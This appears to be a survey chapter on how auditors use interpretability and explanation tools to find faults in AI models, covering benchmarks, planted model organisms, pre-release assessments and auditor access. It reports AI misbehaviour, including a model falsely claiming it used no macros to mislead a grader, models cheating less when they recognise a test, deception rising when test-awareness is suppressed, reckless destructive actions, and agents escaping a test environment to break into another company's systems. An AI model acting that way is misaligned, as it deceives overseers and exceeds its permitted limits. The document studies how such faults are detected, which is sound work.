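An internal tool can look useful merely because it reveals something the auditor could have learned by asking. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, set a limit on what a tool can add. Let $D$ be a record of the model's past answers, $V$ the model's own explanation, and $W$ the tool's output. The auditor wants to predict the model's answer $Y$ to a new input $X$. With the best possible use of the information, the gain in accuracy from the tool satisfies

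$$0 \le \mathrm{Acc}(D,V,W) - \mathrm{Acc}(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

where $I$ is how much the tool's output tells the auditor about the answer beyond what the rest already reveals. If $I$ is 0.02 (measured with natural logarithms), the gain cannot exceed 10 percentage points. If $I$ is zero, the tool adds nothing, however much it reveals about the model in other respects.

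The experiment used 720 trained versions of a small model, Gemma 2 2B. Each made yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information called fields. Its hidden rule was a decision tree that used one to four of the fields. Training controlled what an auditor could learn by asking. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned no explanation, and a third learned to describe a false rule based on other fields. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool, and predicted further decisions. The table gives the agent's accuracy in percent.

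| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Vote among matching decision trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

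RelP, which uses rules derived from LRP, and the plain gradient beat the baseline by about 3 to 5 points. The other internal tools did not reliably beat the baseline, including circuit tracing, which follows influence from feature to feature through the network. When the model's explanations of itself were truthful, asking for them was the most effective method.

The last row of the table comes from a simple program with no access to the model's internals. It took a majority vote among decision trees that agreed with the ten known decisions. It did about as well as the plain gradient, and with false explanations it practically matched RelP. The program had the advantage of assuming the right kind of rule, which an auditor of a real model could not do. Still, a good guess about the form of the rule helped as much as gradients did in some cases.

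Gradients were more useful for identifying which fields mattered. Without explanations, the agent's F1 score on this task was 78.4% with RelP and 61.6% with no tool. This improvement might be more valuable than the gain in accuracy if, for example, the auditor only needs to know whether a model uses a patient's race.

Zhong and colleagues also measured how much the tools' scores depended on whether a field belonged to the rule. After accounting for each field's identity and value, belonging to the rule explained a further 56% of the variation in RelP's scores, 19% in the plain gradient's and 2% in the logit lens's. The field's identity explained 47% of the variation in the logit lens's scores. Those scores mostly reflected what the text was about, which the auditor could already see.

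### Behaviours that nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for strange behaviour in ordinary models, using mostly real users' prompts. Their pipeline, CHIVE, collects 30 responses to each prompt, picks out something unexpected, and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a function that was called with 10 and 2. The function returned values from 2 to 11, but in 26 of 30 responses the model misstated the range, for example as 2 to 9. The mistake came from the parameter names, "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 responses.

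These experiments produced claims for an auditor to judge, such as that renaming the parameters would change the answer. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 judged each claim from the conversation alone or with an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder.

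None of the tools beat the baseline on either main target model. The result was the same with agents from OpenAI and Google, and an automated overnight search for better prompts and settings didn't help. The tools influenced the agent's judgement, but they misled it about as often as they helped. Their output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour without connecting them. Among claims whose edit changed the behaviour, only 0.6% had NLA texts that explicitly stated a cause.

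Karvonen led the development of activation oracles, and the other three researchers had worked on NLAs, so this negative result comes from people who know the tools well. It does not cover steering, because the agent could only read activations. The task is also artificial, since anyone who can run the model can edit the prompt and see what changes. Internal tools would be most useful for questions that can't be answered by editing the prompt.

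An auditor with access to the weights can also investigate a model by training it further. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a model on examples of a suspected behaviour but let only a small, random share $p$ of the trainable parameters change. A model that already has the tendency should learn the behaviour more easily. They measure this with the ratio

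$$R = \frac{e(M_p)}{e(M_1)}$$

where $e$ scores how strongly the trained model shows the behaviour, and $M_1$ is the model trained with all these parameters free to change.

Kane and colleagues tried this method on Qwen3.6 35B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't. With 5% of the parameters free, the ratio was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was 0.00 for lashing out angrily and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier large search had failed to find in the model. The method also separated five models with planted behaviours from normal ones, which ten kinds of prompting attack had failed to do. However, the auditor has to suspect a behaviour first, and Kane and colleagues did not compare the method with other tools in a realistic audit.

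### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

Internal tools helped on some AuditBench models but not on the natural behaviours in CHIVE. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that narrow training makes ideas related to the planted behaviour appear in the activations even when the prompt has nothing to do with them, so an auditor can look for concepts that are missing from the text. The cause of a natural behaviour is more often something in the prompt, such as the name of a parameter, which would be expected to appear in the activations anyway. If this is right, audits of planted behaviours overstate how well internal tools work.

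Careless planting can also make a tool look worse. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 of the Pando models and found that their training had damaged them. They kept 85.7% of the original model's chat quality, but only 46.7% of its score on a measure of how natural its written reasoning looked. Wang and colleagues trained new models on the same rules using DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and both measures improved significantly. The more a model's general abilities improved, the more the logit lens tended to help an agent recover its rule. Damage to the models may therefore partly explain Pando's poor result for the logit lens, although a correlation cannot prove this.

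They also built what they consider a more realistic test by training versions of Llama 3.1 8B to make biased medical decisions. The models favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low doses for Asian patients. An agent audited 163 of them three times each, and a judge scored its description of the bias from 1 to 5.

Internal tools beat questioning alone for some biases but not others. For race, sparse autoencoder features, steering towards honesty and a method related to the logit lens all improved the audits. For age, steering lowered the score by 0.21. Questioning alone worked well when the models mentioned the bias in their written reasoning, and the correlation between the two was 0.79.

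Wang and colleagues recommend DPO for making test models, followed by a partial return to the original weights:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{trained}}$$

In one model with the age bias, setting $q$ to 0.8 left the bias about as strong as before. Smaller values restored more of the model's medical accuracy but weakened the bias too much. Lowering $q$ makes a test model more like its original, but it cannot establish that the planted bias works as a natural one would. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in several ways, since nobody knows which training method best imitates a real fault.

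### Internal tools in assessments before release

The clearest case of an internal tool changing a conclusion comes from Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that in one conversation, NLA texts referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka. The model still replied in Russian when they replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In all five conversations they examined, the NLA texts mentioned the language of the reply well before the model began writing in it.

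This suggested that somebody had translated training prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. The researchers then found training data that fitted this description, so they could attribute the oddity to a fault in the data.

Karvonen and colleagues doubt that the tool was necessary. They report that Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone, both in this case and in the other three published NLA cases they examined. An auditor still has to pick the right guess from several, and a tool that points to it could save time, but the case study does not measure how much time the NLA saved.

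In another case, which concerned possible dishonesty, Opus 4.6 had to use a calculator tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. It reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the NLA texts, the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. The texts referred to deception only where the model wrote its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that it had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. A separate method, which traces the influence of internal features, also supported the finding that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool.

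Claude Mythos Preview had to write a program without macros, but it used one and added a line stating that it had used none. Texts from an NLA made this behaviour look worse by describing the line as a way to mislead a grader. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* makes the stronger claim that the model was thinking about how to avoid detection. Although the false statement is visible in the program, the evidence for the motive comes from NLA texts, which are known to contain errors.

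Anthropic also uses internal tools to check whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model behaves differently elsewhere. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small, tentative experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at one task, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a statement that the task measured agents' behaviour.

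Using NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that Opus 4.6 recognised it was being tested in more than 5% of its responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned it. Nobody can check these readings against what the model believed, but the signs generally became less frequent, as expected, when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. The readings are better for comparing tests than for estimating how often a model recognises one. On a blackmail test, the NLA found fewer signs than the model's own written reasoning contained.

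Steering can test whether a model's recognition that it is being tested affects its behaviour. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested, and deceptive behaviour rose more sharply than in earlier models. This made the results of the ordinary tests less reassuring. The company called the finding moderately concerning but released the model.

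Later system cards, the reports that accompany new models, contain similar findings. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware these actions are transgressive.

For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, an investigator with internal tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it. In 43% of transcripts, the judge connected signs that the model recognised it was being tested to a concrete choice the model made. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how this recognition changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that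 estimate, readers cannot tell how much to discount the good test results.

The main change in Anthropic's overall estimate of alignment risk in 2026 was a rise from "very low" to "low". In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes the rise to incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations, not to any of these findings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published later that month, keeps the estimate at "low".

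## Deciding what explanation tools add to an audit

In an audit, someone searches a model systematically for faults and must report what they did and did not find. Auditors have limited time, and reading heatmaps or activations leaves less of it for testing the model on more data. An explanation tool is therefore worth using if it helps them find something that the same effort on simpler checks would miss.

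### Causes, and faults missing from the test data

A test score measures how often a model fails. An explanation can suggest why, and can also expose a fault in a model that scores well. *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI* (2024) describes a medical example from Caruana and colleagues (2015), who trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that a hospital could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. The model's AUROC was 0.857, but an analysis of its features showed that it predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Doctors had treated these patients more aggressively, so fewer of them died. A hospital that followed the model might have sent them home without that care. The score didn't reveal this fault because it was calculated from records of patients who had received the same kind of care.

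Some tools can also find faults that don't appear in the available data. For example, feature synthesis and trigger inversion can recover a planted trigger that isn't in any of the auditor's images.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) makes the broader claim that studying a model's internals can provide evidence that a fault is absent. Its example is a language model that might adapt its answers to the user's politics. However many even-handed answers the model gives, the next one could still be biased. It would be stronger evidence if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user was conservative or liberal. But a capable model that has just read the user's opinions will almost certainly represent them somewhere, so this test will rarely give a reassuring result.

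### The case for examining data and behaviour directly

Krishnan (2020) argues in *Against Interpretability* that people usually want an interpretable model as a means to another goal, such as avoiding discrimination. If they insist on interpretability when they can reach that goal another way, they mistake one possible solution for the problem. An auditor's obvious alternatives are to examine the training data and test the model's behaviour.

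In the pneumonia case, a table of death rates by medical condition would have shown the odd result for asthma, and changing "no asthma" to "asthma" in some patients' records would have shown whether the model used it. Neither step needs an explanation method, but the auditor has to check every condition or suspect asthma in advance. That is feasible for a hospital record with a fixed list of entries. A photograph has no such list, and nobody would have thought to tabulate source tags before a heatmap highlighted one.

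Krishnan also separates causes from justifications. Pedeferri (2021) explains in a summary of *Against Interpretability* that describing which pathways in a network produced an answer is like answering "why do you think so?" with an account of one's neurons. This is a serious objection to using heatmaps to justify a decision to the person it affects. It matters less when an auditor is looking for a fault, because the auditor needs a cause. Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability.

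Cathy O'Neil, a professional algorithm auditor, goes further in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a reply to Casper and colleagues on her blog, mathbabe. She argues that an auditor should decide whether something is going wrong and leave finding the cause to whoever repairs the system. Combining the two jobs would create a conflict of interest, since an auditor who is also paid for repairs has a reason to find problems they can fix. Her own audits use all the historical data she can get, which shows how the system treated real people.

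This argument is strong for a hiring or insurance system with years of records, but weaker for a new model or a backdoor that nobody has activated yet. Casper and colleagues also point out that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

### Evidence that would settle the question

An experiment could test both sides' predictions. For a particular audit, somebody could plant faults of the suspected kind in copies of the model and give two groups of auditors the same time and money. One group would use the explanation tool, and the other would spend the time and money saved by not using it on more data and behavioural tests. The tool is worth having if its group finds more of the faults without reporting many false ones. AuditBench came close to this design for language models, and the tools it tested for examining a model's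 internals mostly did worse than well-organised prompting.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how far one resource can replace another. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the model each could see, how many queries it could make, and how large it was. The value of access depended on the task:

- **Fairness:** The auditor estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Seeing the internals reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditor's network was large enough. The gap is a property of the outputs, so the outputs already contain what the auditor needs.
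- **Manipulation:** The developer sometimes returned the model's answer to a different input. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no predictions had an AUROC of about 0.50, however many queries it made. The logit added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05.
- **Lies:** The auditor judged whether a language model's reply was a lie. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, the AUROC averaged 0.90. With one hidden layer it was 0.92 after only 100 transcripts, and 0.98 after 3,000.

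Access improved lie detection only for the kind of lie in the training data, where a prompt had told the model to deceive. With full access and the most data, the AUROC was 0.99 on that kind and 0.67 on new kinds. For one new kind, it was close to chance in two models. A tool can therefore do well in an experiment with planted faults and still fail on the fault the auditor is worried about. The auditors in this study were trained classifiers that gave verdicts without explaining them, so the study measured the value of seeing a model's internals and did not test heatmaps.

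### Matching the method to the fault

The table lists a suggested first method for each kind of fault, along with a baseline that takes less effort. Running the baseline first makes sense, because it may be enough.

| Fault | Method to try | Access | Baseline to beat | Check that confirms a finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image cue in one place, such as a tag | Occlusion, or grouped LRP heatmaps | Black-box for occlusion, white-box for LRP | Accuracy by class and by source of the image | Add and remove the cue, with a normal model as a control |
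| Image cue with no location, such as size or colour | Counterfactual images | Usually white-box | Accuracy on images where cue and label come apart | Change only that property |
| Word cue in a text classifier | LIME or leave-one-out, added up over many texts | Black-box | Word counts for each label | Remove the word, and test on texts from another source |
| Wrong training labels | Influence functions | White-box and training data | Training examples with similar activations | Read the examples, correct them and retrain |
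| Adversarial image | Spread of leave-one-out scores | Black-box for outputs, white-box for inner layers | Detectors that use activations without attributions | Have a person label the image |
| Text with swapped words | Word-level differential reaction | Black-box, with logits | Replacing rare words with common synonyms | Undo the suspected swaps and run the model again |
| Prompt injection | Attention scores or a linear probe | White-box | A text classifier based on word counts | Delete the suspect passage and run the model again |
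| Planted image trigger | Feature synthesis or trigger inversion | White-box | The same search on a clean model | Paste the trigger into new images |
| Hidden behaviour in a language model | Sparse autoencoder or natural language autoencoder | White-box | Many varied prompts, including prefilled replies | Reproduce the behaviour in ordinary conversations |

The table leaves out classes missing from the training data, because accuracy by class is the better test for those.

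Faults in a model are easier to confirm than tampered inputs. An auditor can test for a fault by pasting a tag into a thousand pictures overnight, but someone running a filter has to judge each flagged input separately, often without knowing what the original looked like.

### Working through false alarms

Suppose a filter checks a million inputs, of which 1,000 have been tampered with. It catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the 999,000 clean ones. That makes 950 true alarms and 49,950 false ones, so fewer than 2% of the alarms are real. If a person needs one minute for each alarm, checking them all takes about 850 hours.

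In general, if a share $\pi$ of the inputs is tampered with, and the detector catches a share $r$ of those and flags a share $f$ of the clean ones, then the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Reducing the false alarm rate $f$ helps far more than raising the detection rate $r$. Perfect detection would add only 50 true alarms. Cutting $f$ from 5% to 0.1% of clean inputs would leave 999 false alarms, and about 49% of all alarms would be real. For 90% to be real, $f$ would have to be about 0.01%.

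Few published tests can establish such low rates. Yang and colleagues tested ML-LOO on 1,000 clean images per attack, so a false alarm rate of 0.1% would be a single image. A test needs at least 3,000 clean inputs, with no false alarms, to show with 95% confidence that a detector's rate is below 0.1%. Test sets are also usually half tampered, and on such a set the detector that wrongly flags 5% of clean inputs would be right in 95% of its alarms.

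A second check on the flagged inputs can reduce false alarms. If it also keeps 95% of the tampered inputs and 5% of the clean ones, about 900 true alarms and 2,500 false ones remain, so 27% of the alarms are real. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is probably not the case for two detectors based on the same attributions.

The same arithmetic applies when an auditor checks one model for many suspected cues. Suppose the model uses five of 500 possible cues, and a tool flags 80% of those five and 5% of the rest. The auditor gets four real cues and about 25 false ones. This shortlist is useful if the auditor tests every cue on it, but publishing it untested would be misleading.

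### How practitioners look for faults

*Faulty or Ready?* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2023) suggests that developers make little use of these tools. The researchers interviewed 18 people with at least three years' experience in machine learning and some in computer vision. Each had to investigate a hypothetical image model and decide whether to deploy it or fix it first. Their procedures varied widely, and each used their own standards to judge when a model was ready. Most did not know the research on debugging models, and they often overlooked certain kinds of faults.

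The interviews show a gap between research and practice, but they don't show that explanation tools would have closed it. Balayn and colleagues note that many researchers name debugging as a purpose of explanations, but almost none have rigorously tested whether explanations help with it. Because the interviews were about a hypothetical model, they also can't show how many faults people miss in their real work.

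Specialists who try the tools may find them hard to use. In *SoK*, Bhusal, Shin and colleagues (2023) applied nine explanation methods to finding anomalies in system logs, recognising malware and detecting adversarial images. The methods differed widely in which features they marked as important, and security experts found that the explanations poorly matched what they knew about the attacks. The choice of method also affected detection. The plain gradient showed a difference in spread between clean and adversarial images, but integrated gradients showed no statistically significant difference.

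### What auditors may see

Most of the methods in the table need more than a model's outputs. Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of access besides black-box and white-box. Grey-box access reveals some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words. Outside-the-box access covers training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, regard black-box access as the minimum an audit needs. It carries fewer risks than deeper access, and its results faithfully reflect how the system behaves. Developers worry that deeper access could leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues propose three safeguards that other industries or AI companies already use in some form. Auditors can run their code on the model through an interface that doesn't let anyone copy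 the weights. They can work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Contracts and laws can penalize leaks, as they do in financial auditing.

In practice, developers decide how much access auditors get. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, reports that outside evaluators often got only black-box access and that access to internals was very limited. That summer, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers from the evaluation organisation METR spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, so in that respect they had less than black-box access. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information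 from their report.

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they would welcome evaluators who work inside their companies. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that a letter backed by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions for such arrangements. Both companies publicly supported the evaluators' editorial independence, but Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said the companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Such control could particularly affect findings from explanation tools, since details of a model's internals may be both evidence of a fault and a trade secret.

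The law does little to settle these questions. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, which it defines narrowly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in did not trigger this duty, according to Goyal and colleagues. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require independent audits, incident reports and model cards (short documents that describe a model), with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. But Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House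 floor by mid-September, and in late November Goyal and colleagues still described the audit requirement as a proposal. Even if the bill passes, an auditor will need access to weights or activations to use most of these tools.

### What an audit report should state

Readers can't judge a finding without knowing how the auditor got it. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Krishna and colleagues, who compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey therefore propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions, so that readers can see the assumptions behind each heatmap. An audit report needs at least four things:

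- **The method and its settings.** For integrated gradients, these include the output it explains, the baseline input and the number of steps. For a sparse autoencoder, they include the layer and the training data. The report should also state what access the auditor had.
- **The baseline.** If word counts or accuracy by hospital found the same fault, the explanation tool added nothing to that finding.
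- **The result on planted faults.** This includes the kinds of faults, how many the tool found and how many false ones it reported.
- **What the auditor did not search.** Examples are classes, languages, types of trigger and layers of the network.

A model's owner can make its explanations look harmless, so readers of an audit also need to know who chose the inputs and who ran the explanation method.

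Finding no faults in a model is stronger evidence when the tool has reliably found planted faults of the same kind. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that an X-ray model relies on a hospital tag, and the same chance that it relies on blur. In tests on copies of the model, an explanation tool found 18 of 20 planted tag faults but only 3 of 20 planted blur faults. The tool then finds neither fault in the real model. If it produces no false alarms and natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the chance that the model relies on a tag falls to about 1%, but the chance that it relies on blur falls only to about 9%. Summarizing both searches as "no spurious cues found" would be accurate, but it would hide that the auditor has learned almost nothing about blur.
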